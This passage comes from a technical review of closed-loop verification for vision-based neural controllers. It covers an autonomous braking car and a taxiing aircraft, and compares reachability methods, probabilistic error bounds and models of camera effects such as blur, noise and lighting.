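In each window, m is the mean brightness, s² is the variance, s_ab is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical images score 1. A smooth grey patch of the right brightness scores close to 0 where the recorded image has strong edges, because the covariance is zero.

| Version | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | SSIM |
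|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Generator by Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour | Generator by Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models are clearly better by SSIM, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Their training directly rewarded high SSIM and used other drives from the same collection. The colour model also received the correct height of the sun for each test frame. The older generators had their latents set to zero, and Cai and colleagues never published those generators' training images.

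Even the smallest pixel error, 0.118, is 30 levels of an 8-bit image, so the gap between the renderer and the simulator is much larger than the 1 to 8 levels that robustness proofs usually cover. Part of this error may not affect the distance estimate, but the pixel error doesn't show how much.

The differences are smaller on the taxiing aircraft. A world model with 50,000 parameters reached an SSIM of 0.867 and a larger one reached 0.904, compared with 0.849 for the fully connected generator of Katz and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues did not run a closed-loop proof with either world model.

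### Five ways to settle a cell

To decide as many cells as possible, Akinwande and colleagues combine several methods.

The program tries falsification first because it takes little compute. It simulates 5,000 random starting states per cell with random latents, and recalculates every collision in higher precision. If a collision is confirmed, the cell counts as falsified. The program then excludes the whole cell from the area marked safe, even though it may contain many safe states, so that this area never includes a known collision.

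A falsified cell shows that the surrogate system can crash, but not that the real car can, because the collision might depend on an image that no camera would take. This distinction affects few cells on this benchmark, because in about 3,300 cells some cars would crash whatever the camera recorded.

Forward analysis follows a cell step by step. After each step, it stores a box of distances and speeds without rounding the box up to grid cells, which avoids the problem that limited Cai and colleagues. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed drops to zero while the shortest possible distance is still positive.

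If forward analysis fails, the program adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds and divides the cell into 2×2, 4×4 or 6×6 pieces. The smallest of these pieces measure 10 cm by 0.05 m/s. Three cells needed 12×12 pieces. Smaller pieces give narrower command ranges, but the program must prove every piece safe before it can mark the cell as safe.

Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps, as Cai and colleagues did. It carries formulas that bound the current state in terms of the starting state and all the latents so far, rather than a box. It contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that boxes lose little precision in this system. The critical corner moves forward exactly, and dividing the cells has already narrowed the command range.

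Backward analysis starts from the collision and asks which earlier states could lead to it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define the backward set for an unsafe set A and t steps as

{ s : R(t, s) ∩ A ≠ ∅ }

These are all the states from which at least one run is in A after t steps. An over-approximation is again enough for a proof.

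*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions by splitting the T steps of a run into F forward and B backward steps. If the forward set after F steps doesn't overlap the backward set for the remaining B steps, the run cannot end in A. Each calculation covers only part of the run, so less surplus builds up.

For the braking car, this can shorten the proof. Suppose a car is 40 m from the obstacle, moving at 18 m/s, and forward analysis shows that the command never falls below 0.7. After 23 steps, the car has slowed to 10.7 m/s and has 23.3 m left. Even without further braking, it would stop within 23.1 m. The backward set therefore doesn't contain this state, and the program can skip all later images. Forward analysis alone would have to continue until the car stops, after 58 steps.

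### How many cells the procedure settled

Akinwande and colleagues kept Cai and colleagues' generator for the grey version, including its narrow latent range, so that they could compare the results directly. They used their own renderer for the colour version. The car receives 20 commands per second in both versions.

| Cells decided by | Grey, older generator | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
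| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Better slopes and smaller pieces | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

On the grey version, the procedure decided all 10,000 cells, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. It took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on those 3,868 cells. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method, but Cai and colleagues report that figure in their appendix for the version with 10 commands per second.

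This is a considerable improvement on *Closing the Loop*, an earlier paper in which Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of the 3,868 open cells, all but 11 of them by showing that the car would stop without braking. They expected the remaining cells to require splitting individual neurons into cases, but their new procedure settled every cell of the grey version with neuron splitting switched off.

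Backward analysis decided a large share of the cells, but these appear to be the ones in which the controller doesn't matter. The 3,774 cells it decided on the grey version are exactly the sum of the 2,669 cells from Cai and colleagues and the 1,105 cells that are safe without braking. Forward analysis should be able to decide these cells too, since this requires only that the command is never below 0. The published procedure runs forward analysis first, and it is not clear why that step left them open.

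The main achievement is the 2,762 cells decided by the other methods. In these cells, safety depends on the command, so the program had to prove that the networks brake hard enough for every image the generator can produce. The results also suggest that the controller is good, since it failed in only about 150 of the cells where full braking would have saved every car.

In the colour version, backward analysis must have done more, because 4,216 is at least 440 more than the number of cells that are safe without braking. The extra cells probably resemble the example of the car at 18 m/s, where a few steps of forward analysis reach a state from which the car can roll to a stop.

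Akinwande and colleagues describe the colour version as more than 80% resolved, but about 7,100 cells have the same verdict whatever the camera records. If the procedure settled all of those, it has decided about 1,100 of the 2,900 cells in which the images matter. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so their number is little evidence of whether the method could handle them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the complete colour map would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, based on the grey version, where the last fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours.

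The colour result still covers much more variation than the grey one. Each proved cell is safe for every height of the sun between 0° and 90°, even if the height changes from one frame to the next. The renderer has no input for clouds, rain or a different car ahead, and the proofs don't cover them.

### What attention costs

The colour result also required a change to the car's perception network. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the network released by Cai and colleagues, which had an attention layer, with a convolutional one. They report that with the released colour generator, the verification problem didn't fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 graphics processor, although Cai and colleagues had obtained results for the colour version at 10 commands per second.

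Unlike a convolutional layer, an attention layer calculates its weights from the image. For each position i, it computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the image. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢ_K))

K is the number of positions. The attention layer then multiplies the weights by a third set of values, which also depends on the image, and adds up the results. It therefore needs two rounds of products with a softmax between them, and each round has a surplus like that of the McCormick planes. The number of weights grows with K², so a 16×16 grid of positions has 256² = 65,536 weights.

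Softmax also causes a loss of dependency when a tool bounds its weights separately. With two positions whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. The tool then has to allow for both weights being 0.88 at once, a total of 1.76, although the real total is always 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to avoid this loss. Verification tools usually need the smallest value of a weighted sum c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K. The paper proves that this minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. The positions with the smallest c have their highest scores, and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the positions by c, a tool only has to find the dividing point, which means trying K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K. In the example with two positions, c₁ = c₂ = 1 gives a minimum of exactly 1.

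On small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8% with an ε of 0.03. For all ten digits and an ε of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. The method gives the best possible bound for independent score ranges, but it can't recover links between the scores once the tool has discarded them. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the verification of such networks as "at a very early stage".

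Akinwande and colleagues measured how much harder attention makes closed-loop verification. They ran verification for about ten GPU-hours on each of three perception networks, starting with a block of 100 cells that covers distances of 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds of 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. If a run finished the block, it continued with other unresolved cells. No cell in the block is safe without braking, so every proof there depends on the images.

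| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Time per cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.383 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 min | 0.166 m |

The first two networks have similar sizes and nearly the same accuracy, so attention seems to have roughly doubled the time per cell. The network of the released size took more than five times as long per cell as the small one with attention, but its distance estimates are more than twice as accurate, so a manufacturer would probably prefer to install it. At 58 minutes per cell, the 2,900 cells in which the images matter would take about 2,800 GPU-hours if the other cells are no harder than those in the block.

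## Can measured errors replace a proof about the perception network?

All the proofs about the braking car had to pass sets of images through its perception network, and for the most accurate network a single cell took almost an hour. An alternative is to replace the camera and the perception network with a statement about the error in the network's estimate, then verify the controller against that statement. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes this as moving the problem from image space to a low-dimensional state space.

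Suppose the braking car moves at up to 20 m/s, and a rule applies the full brakes once the estimated distance falls below 29 m. By the plant's equations, the car needs just under 26 m to stop. If the estimate is never more than 2 m too long, it delays braking by at most 2 m, and waiting for the next image adds at most 1 m. The car therefore has at least 26 m left when it brakes. This proof holds for any camera, network and weather, provided that the error bound holds.

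There are different kinds of statement one can make about the error:

- A worst-case statement limits the error for every image the camera can take. It makes the proof fully sound, but proving the statement itself again requires a description of all possible images.
- A probabilistic statement limits how often the error is too large. Test images can support it if they come from the same distribution as the images in operation.
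- A sampled statement covers only the states that someone has tried, such as the points of a grid.

An average error is not enough for any of these because it does not show how large the worst errors are. The convolutional braking network, for example, is off by 0.384 m on average, but its worst errors could be larger.

### How much error can the controller tolerate?

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues look for a function M that maps each state s to a set of estimates. If the network's estimate always lies in M(s), whatever the state and surroundings, and the system is safe for every estimate in M(s), then the real system is safe too. They consider the first condition hard or impossible to prove, so they construct M to satisfy the second and then measure how often the first holds.

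They begin with an invariant, a set of states that the vehicle must never leave, such as all positions within its lane. They divide this set into regions and construct M for each region in two steps:

1. Linear regression on recorded data finds the network's typical estimate for each true value. This becomes the centre of M(s), so M accounts for systematic errors.
2. A solver finds the estimate closest to this centre that would make the vehicle leave the invariant in one step, from any state in the region. The radius of M(s) is just below that distance.

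For example, suppose a car is d metres from the middle of its lane, and the controller uses an estimate d̂ of that distance to move the car to d′ = d − 0.5 d̂. The car has to stay within 2 m of the middle. Suppose also that the typical estimate is 0.9 d + 0.1 in the region from 0 to 2 m. At d = 2, the typical estimate is 1.9, and the car leaves the lane if d̂ is negative, so the radius has to be below 1.9 m. For a region from 0 to 1 m, the radius can be almost 3 m. Smaller regions therefore allow larger errors where the car is far from the edge.

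Every permitted estimate keeps the vehicle inside the invariant, so checking one step is enough for a run of any length. Over-approximation error can't accumulate over 238 steps the way it does in a reachable set.

Hsieh and colleagues also verify the controller's code with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs. They replace perception with a function that may return any estimate in M(s). Checking the code can reveal errors that a proof about the formulas would miss. For instance, the steering formula contains an arctangent of a fraction, but C programs often use atan2 instead to avoid dividing by zero.

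Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles, an electric car that keeps its lane and a robot that follows rows of corn. The car uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512×256-pixel colour images. It starts up to 1.2 m from the middle of the lane, with a heading error of up to 15°, and must stay within 2 m of the middle. Under some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside M. In other parts of the state space the match was poor, which they attribute to the strictness of their invariant. The lane example suggests how strictness can have this effect, since a car exactly in the middle can't tolerate any error if its distance from the middle must never increase.

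Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a 90% match as a 90% probability that the car is safe, because they drew the test states and surroundings from a uniform distribution and real driving may follow a different one. The figure can also be too pessimistic. The most critical state in a region determines the radius for the whole region, so an estimate outside M may be harmless at other states in that region. In the journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues therefore refer to approximations of the perception model.

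*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML Enabled Systems* (2023) calls such a set of tolerable errors a perception contract and learns it from a finite set of images. The contracts learned for a lane-tracking car and a crop-row robot reportedly also fitted new images well. A contract is useful even without a proof that the network meets it, because it shows developers where accuracy matters most.

### A confusion matrix in a model checker

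Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, calculate a probability of failure instead. They study Boeing's taxiing network, which has 24 layers and reads 360×200-pixel colour images, so it is much larger than the 8×16-pixel version used in most proofs. Its size doesn't matter here because they only need to run it on test images.

They divide the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three ranges of about 23° each. A confusion matrix then counts how often the network puts an image into each range. This is the matrix for the heading, from 11,108 images:

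| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft points to the right, the controller receives the correct range with a probability of 51.6%, "straight ahead" with a probability of 37.7%, and "left" with a probability of 10.7%. These probabilities, a second matrix for the position, a simple controller and simplified equations of motion together define a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns by more than 35°, within a given number of steps.

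The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The probabilities in the matrix are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result with another tool, FACT. FACT could not handle more than four steps within two hours. The intervals leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. The table has a zero for aircraft that point left and appear to point right, but with 2,101 images, the true probability could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

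The Markov chain also draws a new error at every step, independent of the last. Consecutive images usually show nearly the same scene in the same light, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next. In the table, the heading estimate is wrong 48.4% of the time when the aircraft points right. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 11%, but if the same cause affects all three images, it can be as high as 48%. A controller that recovers easily from single errors might not recover from a long series of them.

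The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested. They extracted rules that use the network's neuron values to indicate when an estimate is likely to be wrong. If an image fails this check, the system takes another one, and after a set number of failures it hands over to the pilot. In the data, 82.1% of the images passed. The model treats repeated attempts as independent, so three failures in a row have a probability of only 0.6%. In the model, the safeguard lowered the probability of an accident, and the system rarely called the pilot. But a real camera's next image, taken a moment later, will probably show the same thing and fail again.

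Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case", and averaging can hide dangerous conditions. Suppose a network makes errors on 1% of images taken in good light and 20% of those taken in bad light, and a tenth of the test images were taken in bad light. The average error rate is 2.9%, but an aircraft that taxis in bad light faces a 20% error rate at every step.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) therefore treats each environmental condition as a separate scenario with its own error probabilities. A proof rule combines the scenarios and bounds the probability of failure even if the conditions change arbitrarily during a run. The two case studies are again the taxiing aircraft and a simulated model racing car that uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The method still needs representative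 data for every scenario.

### Working backwards through a grid of simulated images

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use the simulator X-Plane to take a picture at every point of a grid of states, run the network on each picture and record the resulting command. From these commands they compute all starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway, without modeling the error.

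Let l(s) = 10 − |p| be the distance to the edge of the runway, which is negative if the aircraft is off it. V(s, t) is the smallest value of l between time t and the end of the run, for an aircraft in state s at time t. If V is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. In small time steps of length δ, V follows the rule

V(s, t) = min( l(s), V(s′, t + δ) )

where s′ is the state one step later. At the end of the run, V equals l, and the calculation works backwards from there. The method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability after the differential equation that this rule becomes when the steps get infinitely short.

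The calculation needs only one image per grid point, because the network always gives the same command there. Chakraborty and Bansal used 101 values each for the position across the runway, the position along it and the heading, a total of 1,030,301 points. This took about 6.5 hours. They estimate that simulating a complete run from every point would have taken 67.5 days.

The resulting map revealed a failure in the morning from a starting position near the 110 m mark. The network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on at night, because the marking was too dark to see. From another starting position, the aircraft failed only at night, because the network couldn't detect the centreline. Random simulation needed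 145 runs on average to find the side-marking failure once.

They also computed the map for an aircraft with perfect estimates. The difference between the two maps shows which failures are due to the network and which would happen anyway.

However, the result isn't a proof, because the network could give a different command between grid points, which are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading. Each map also covers only one time of day. Adding the height of the sun as a fourth variable with 101 values would increase the analysis time from 6.5 hours to 27 days. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal had to use a coarser grid for most of the variables, and the analysis still took 6.5 days.

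### A small copy of the whole controller

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) combines a proof with a measured error. It approximates an image-based controller with several small networks that compute the command from a low-dimensional input. Geng and colleagues obtain these networks by distillation, as with the runway image generator, but use a form of distillation that also makes them easier to verify. They use existing tools to compute the reachable sets of the system with the small networks, then enlarge those sets by a statistical bound on the difference between the small networks and the original controller.

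This method produces no images, unlike the same group's later generator without latents. The original controller can be any size, because nobody has to analyse it layer by layer.

The accuracy of the copy determines how useful the proof is. Suppose the copy commands full braking from 18 m/s, and the original's command may differ by up to 0.05. The guaranteed deceleration then falls from 7.93 to 7.66 m/s², which adds about 0.7 m to the stopping distance. That is usually acceptable. A difference of 0.5 would add more than 10 m.

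### Why NNV needs 9,230 samples

NNV's probabilistic mode follows a similar idea for a single network. It first searches for counterexamples at random. If it finds none, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the network on random inputs and trains a simpler surrogate to predict the outputs.
2. It draws a second sample, the calibration sample, and measures the surrogate's error on each input.
3. It sorts these errors and selects one near the top of the list.
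4. It enlarges the surrogate's output set by this error and checks the property on the result, which is an ordinary star set.

Tumlin and colleagues tried this on the object detector TinyYOLO, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. They chose three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and NNV verified all three in 111 to 132 seconds each. They used 9,230 calibration samples per property, which gives at least 99.9% confidence that the set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of all inputs, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them.

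One can derive this number. Let q be the error that 99.9% of inputs stay below. If NNV used the largest of m measured errors, the bound would be too small only if all m errors were below q, which has a probability of 0.999^m. This falls to 0.1% at m = 6,905. If it used the second-largest error, the bound would be too small if at most one error were q or higher. The condition is then

0.999^m + m · 0.001 · 0.999^(m−1) ≤ 0.001

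and the smallest m that satisfies it is exactly 9,230. NNV therefore seems to discard the largest error and use the second largest. This takes 2,325 more samples, but a single extreme error can no longer determine the bound. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* allows any rank ℓ in the sorted list. For errors that vary continuously, the share of inputs below the ℓ-th smallest error follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, which gives the same two conditions.

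The simpler conformal rule used for the generator without latents would need only 999 samples to cover a new input with 99.9% probability. But that probability is an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. If the bound is the largest of 999 errors, it has only a 63% chance of covering at least 99.9% of inputs.

The number of samples doesn't depend on how many neurons are unstable, so the method suits networks that are too large for star sets alone. But the remaining 0.1% can include many images. The YOLO network that Kaulen and colleagues describe, probably the same one, reads 52×52-pixel colour images, or 8,112 colour values. If each value of an 8-bit image can rise or fall by one level or stay the same, there are about 10^3870 images, and 0.1% of them is about 10^3867.

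An attacker would look for these images. In the taxiing experiments by Julian and colleagues, a targeted search succeeded where random disturbances did not. The probabilistic guarantee may be good enough for accidental noise.

### What 99.9% means over a whole run

In a closed loop, the error bound has to hold at every step. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. If the error in the distance estimate exceeds its bound with a probability of 0.1% per step, the probability of this happening at least once in a 238-step braking run is at most 23.8%. The guaranteed probability that the error stays within its bound for the whole run is therefore only about 76%. If the errors were independent, it would be 79%.

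The proof no longer covers the other 24% of runs. The car doesn't necessarily crash in them, because a single wrong estimate may do little harm. Guaranteeing 99.9% for the whole run with the union bound requires a failure probability of about 0.0004% per step. With the second-largest error, that takes around 2.2 million independent calibration images instead of 9,230.

Even this calculation assumes that the images at each step come from the same distribution as the calibration images. But in a closed loop, the controller's commands influence which images the camera takes next. For example, few images in a random sample of the runway would show the side marking from the position where it confuses the network. Once the network starts to follow the marking, though, the aircraft keeps it in view, so an error that is rare in the sample persists during the run.

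A new controller can cause the same problem even if the perception network doesn't change. If the controller takes corners more tightly, for example, the camera will take more images from positions that were rare in the old data.

### Bounds for whole runs or for parts of the state space

One solution is to calibrate on whole runs, as in the tests of the generator without latents, using only the largest error from each run. With 9,230 runs, a new run stays within the bound at every step with a probability of 99.9%, again at 99.9% confidence, without adding up 238 probabilities. The images within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. These runs contain up to 2.2 million images, about as many as the union bound required, but the data now include the effect of the controller on the images.

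If 6,905 independent runs finish without a crash, one can already claim with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of such runs are safe, without a proof or any verification tool. A measured error bound is more useful than a count of crashes for checking several safety properties with the same data, or for finding out how much margin is left. But the bound depends on the controller that produced the runs, so a new controller needs new runs.

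Another solution is to use a separate error bound for each part of the state space, as Hsieh et al. and Păsăreanu et al. do in different ways. If the bound for the edge of the runway comes from images taken there, it matters less how often the controller steers the aircraft to the edge. One can also test a new controller against the same bounds.

The difficulty is the amount of data. The taxiing study by Katz and colleagues has 16,384 cells, so 9,230 images per cell would add up to 151 million images. At the speed Chakraborty and Bansal achieved, producing and analysing them would take about 40 days. Even with a confidence of 99.9% per cell, up to 16 of the bounds could be expected to be too small. The 15 combinations of position and heading used by Păsăreanu and colleagues would need only 138,450 images, but each combination covers 3.2 m and about 23°, so the errors within it may differ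 widely.

Separate bounds also don't fully remove the influence of the past. Suppose again that the network makes errors on 1% of images in good light and 20% in bad light, and that a tenth of the calibration images for the runway's edge show bad light. The measured error rate at the edge is 2.9%. But if the aircraft mainly drifts to the edge when the light is bad, half of its visits there may happen in bad light, which would make the real error rate 10.5%. Position alone doesn't reveal this difference, so one would need separate bounds for each combination of position and lighting, which again multiplies the amount of data needed.

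*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sampled runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and then validates the guarantee with data from the environment where the system will operate. It treats the surroundings at each step as a random draw from an unknown distribution that characterizes the environment. Validation can reveal that the new environment differs from the one sampled for the model, but it needs new data each time. For a vehicle that travels between many places and seasons, somebody has to decide when the environment has changed enough to repeat the validation.

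## Which behaviour of real cameras is still missing from the models?

In the closed-loop proofs described so far, the picture varies only with the vehicle's state and sometimes with the height of the sun or a few latents that have no physical meaning. A real picture also depends on the weather, the lens, the sensor, the image-processing software and when the image arrives.

The table lists camera effects in order from the scene to the network. "Exact" means that an ImageStar contains every image the effect could produce from one fixed picture, and no others. In a closed loop the picture itself is uncertain, so the ImageStar usually also includes images that could not occur.

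| Stage | Effect | How it could enter a proof | Can verifiers bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Brightness, contrast | Gain and offset for all pixels | Exact |
| Scene | Haze | Blend of every pixel with white | Exact if the haze is uniform |
| Scene | Sun, shadows, other objects | Physical latents of a renderer | Yes, if the renderer includes them |
| Lens | Fixed distortion | Fixed resampling of the picture | Exact |
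| Lens | Dirt, drops | Free pixel ranges within a patch | Yes, one patch position at a time |
| Lens | Glare | Known pattern of varying strength | Exact, but the pattern moves with the camera |
| Lens, motion | Blur | Parameterised kernel | Exact |
| Sensor | Noise | Range for every pixel | Yes, but with one input per pixel |
| Sensor | Rolling shutter | A separate time for each row | Only with a model that includes motion |
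| Processing | Automatic gain | Gain as an extra state variable | Yes, with surplus |
| Processing | Compression | Rounding errors of frequencies | Yes, but with many inputs |
| Processing | Resizing by averaging | Affine layer | Exact |
| Timing | Delay, dropped frames | Old images or commands as extra states | Yes, with more states and cases |

### Light, weather and other objects

Brightness and contrast are the easiest effects to include. Estornell and colleagues model them as ψp + φ, where ψ scales the pixel value p and φ shifts it. For a recorded picture, p is a constant, so an ImageStar needs only two generators, the picture itself for ψ and an image of ones for φ. A camera can't store values above 255, but a ReLU can express this limit, since min(x, 255) = 255 − ReLU(255 − x).

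*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) lists earlier methods that verify networks against changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation by placing an extra layer in front of the network. The same approach works for bias fields, in which the brightness changes smoothly across the image. For example, six generators are enough if the gain is a quadratic polynomial of the pixel's position.

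In a closed loop, p depends on the state, so ψp is a product of two uncertain quantities and needs a relaxation like the McCormick planes. Estornell and colleagues include ψ and φ in their definitions, but their closed-loop analysis covers only object movements.

Haze blends each pixel with white. In real fog, the share of the original colour that remains falls with distance, for example as e^(−0.03 Z) for an object Z metres away. At that rate, a dark car that differs from the road by 200 grey levels in clear air would differ by 110 levels at 20 m and by 33 at 60 m. A proof that applies the same haze to every pixel doesn't cover this variation within a single picture.

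Shadows and other objects have no such formula. *Abstract Rendering* (2025), a promising approach, computes the set of all images that can arise from an uncertain scene and a continuous range of camera poses. It works on Gaussian splats, a scene format made of many soft, coloured blobs. Programs can learn these blobs from photographs, so nobody has to list the surfaces of a real place by hand. The method describes both the camera and the scene by linear sets, so the blobs' colours or positions can vary too. One of the difficult steps is bounding the inverse of the matrix that describes each blob's shape. A scene learned this way still contains only the objects that were there when someone photographed it.

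### Blur as a single number

The usual pixel ranges represent blur poorly because blur changes neighbouring pixels together. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) makes the same criticism of local robustness for filtering operations in general.

Brückner and Lomuscio describe blur by a kernel, a small filter like those in a convolutional layer. A variable z moves the kernel from "no change" at 0 to full blur at 1. For a horizontal smear over three pixels, the kernel is

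( z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3 )

Suppose a row of the picture has the values 30, 30, 230, 230, with the edge of a dark car in the middle. The two pixels at the edge become

30 + 66.7 z and 230 − 66.7 z

As z grows, one gets brighter and the other darker by the same amount. Since the formulas are linear in z, the blurred pictures form an ImageStar with one generator, however large the picture is.

An older method is meant to cover every kernel of a given size at once by letting each pixel take any value between the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood. Both edge pixels could then independently take any value from 30 to 230, so the set would include a picture with the edge reversed.

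Brückner and Lomuscio compared the two methods on 50 CIFAR-10 images using ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of the 50 cases their own method proved.

| Kernel size | Maximum z | Box blur | Motion blur at 45° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3×3 | 1.0 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 9×9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9×9 | 1.0 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

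The tool found counterexamples in all the other cases, and no query timed out. With the older method, it found a counterexample for every image, even at 3×3, but those counterexamples may be images that no blur could produce.

Using a single variable also leaves out shorter smears. With a nine-pixel smear and z = 0.5, the model produces a sharp picture with a faint nine-pixel smear on top. A real camera that moves half as far produces a five-pixel smear, which isn't in the set. Mixing kernels of 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels, each with its own coefficient, would include it. This would take four generators, and the analysis would still be exact.

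The kernel is also the same everywhere in the picture, which suits a shaking camera better than one that moves forward. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. In the earlier pinhole example, the point 80 pixels from the middle moves 0.8 pixels in that time, while a point straight ahead doesn't move.

Real pictures contain noise as well as blur. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) introduces a tool, VeriDou, that handles both at once. With a restricted set of motion blurs, VeriDou proved 156 to 185 cases safe, depending on the angle, but with arbitrary blur kernels and noise together, it proved only 53 to 126. The second test also allows many more kernels, so the figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the noise.

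All of these proofs are open-loop. Parameshwaran and Wang cover motion blur for a driving controller by using a learned image generator trained on blurs of one to six pixels, but their analysis doesn't include the car's motion either.

### A blur model measured in the laboratory

The blur model with the best evidence comes from *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), which studies an airborne infrared wildfire detector by Elbit Systems. A network with three convolutional layers takes two 25×25-pixel images of the same spot, one from before the suspected fire and one with it, and outputs a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

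A young fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on how the optics spread its light over the surrounding 5×5 pixels. This spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function that computes the spread from the fire's position within the pixel and a blur parameter, and confirmed in laboratory measurements that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

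The function contains operations that verification tools don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. They joined this network to the detector and used α,β-CROWN to check whether the score stays above the threshold for all permitted positions, blur parameters and fire intensities. They ran one query for each of 2,011 recorded backgrounds, with a limit of four hours on one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251.

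The share of timeouts is surprisingly high for a problem with only four inputs and a detector of 92,481 parameters. α,β-CROWN took less than five minutes per background to check a simpler, one-input property, that making a fire up to twice as intense never lowers the score. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds and disproved it for 877.

The laboratory measurements justify the blur model but don't quite complete the proof. Refaeli and colleagues checked the imitating network only on sample inputs and plan to verify it later. They argue that its error is smaller than the sensor's noise, but the queries don't include noise, and even small changes can affect a network's output. A strict proof could add a small range to each of the 25 pixels, which would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29. Each proof also holds for only one recorded background.

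### Noise, exposure and compression

Noise is random and has no strict upper limit, so somebody has to choose one. If the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one grey level, a range of three standard deviations covers a single pixel 99.7% of the time, but it covers all 1,024 pixels of a grey braking frame in only about 6% of frames. With six standard deviations, the chance that any pixel leaves its range during a run of 238 frames is about 0.05%. This corresponds to an ε of 6/255, which is within the usual range of robustness benchmarks. But letting each pixel vary adds 1,024 inputs to every step of the closed-loop proof.

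Shrinking a picture by averaging every 100 pixels into one reduces independent noise to a tenth. But the taxiing network's preprocessing averages only the 16 brightest pixels in each square of 256, which favours pixels that noise has made too bright. On a uniform surface, the result is too bright by almost two standard deviations of the noise on average. The final correction of the overall brightness removes this error only if it is the same in every square. The proofs about this network start from the 8×16-pixel image, so they don't cover the preprocessing.

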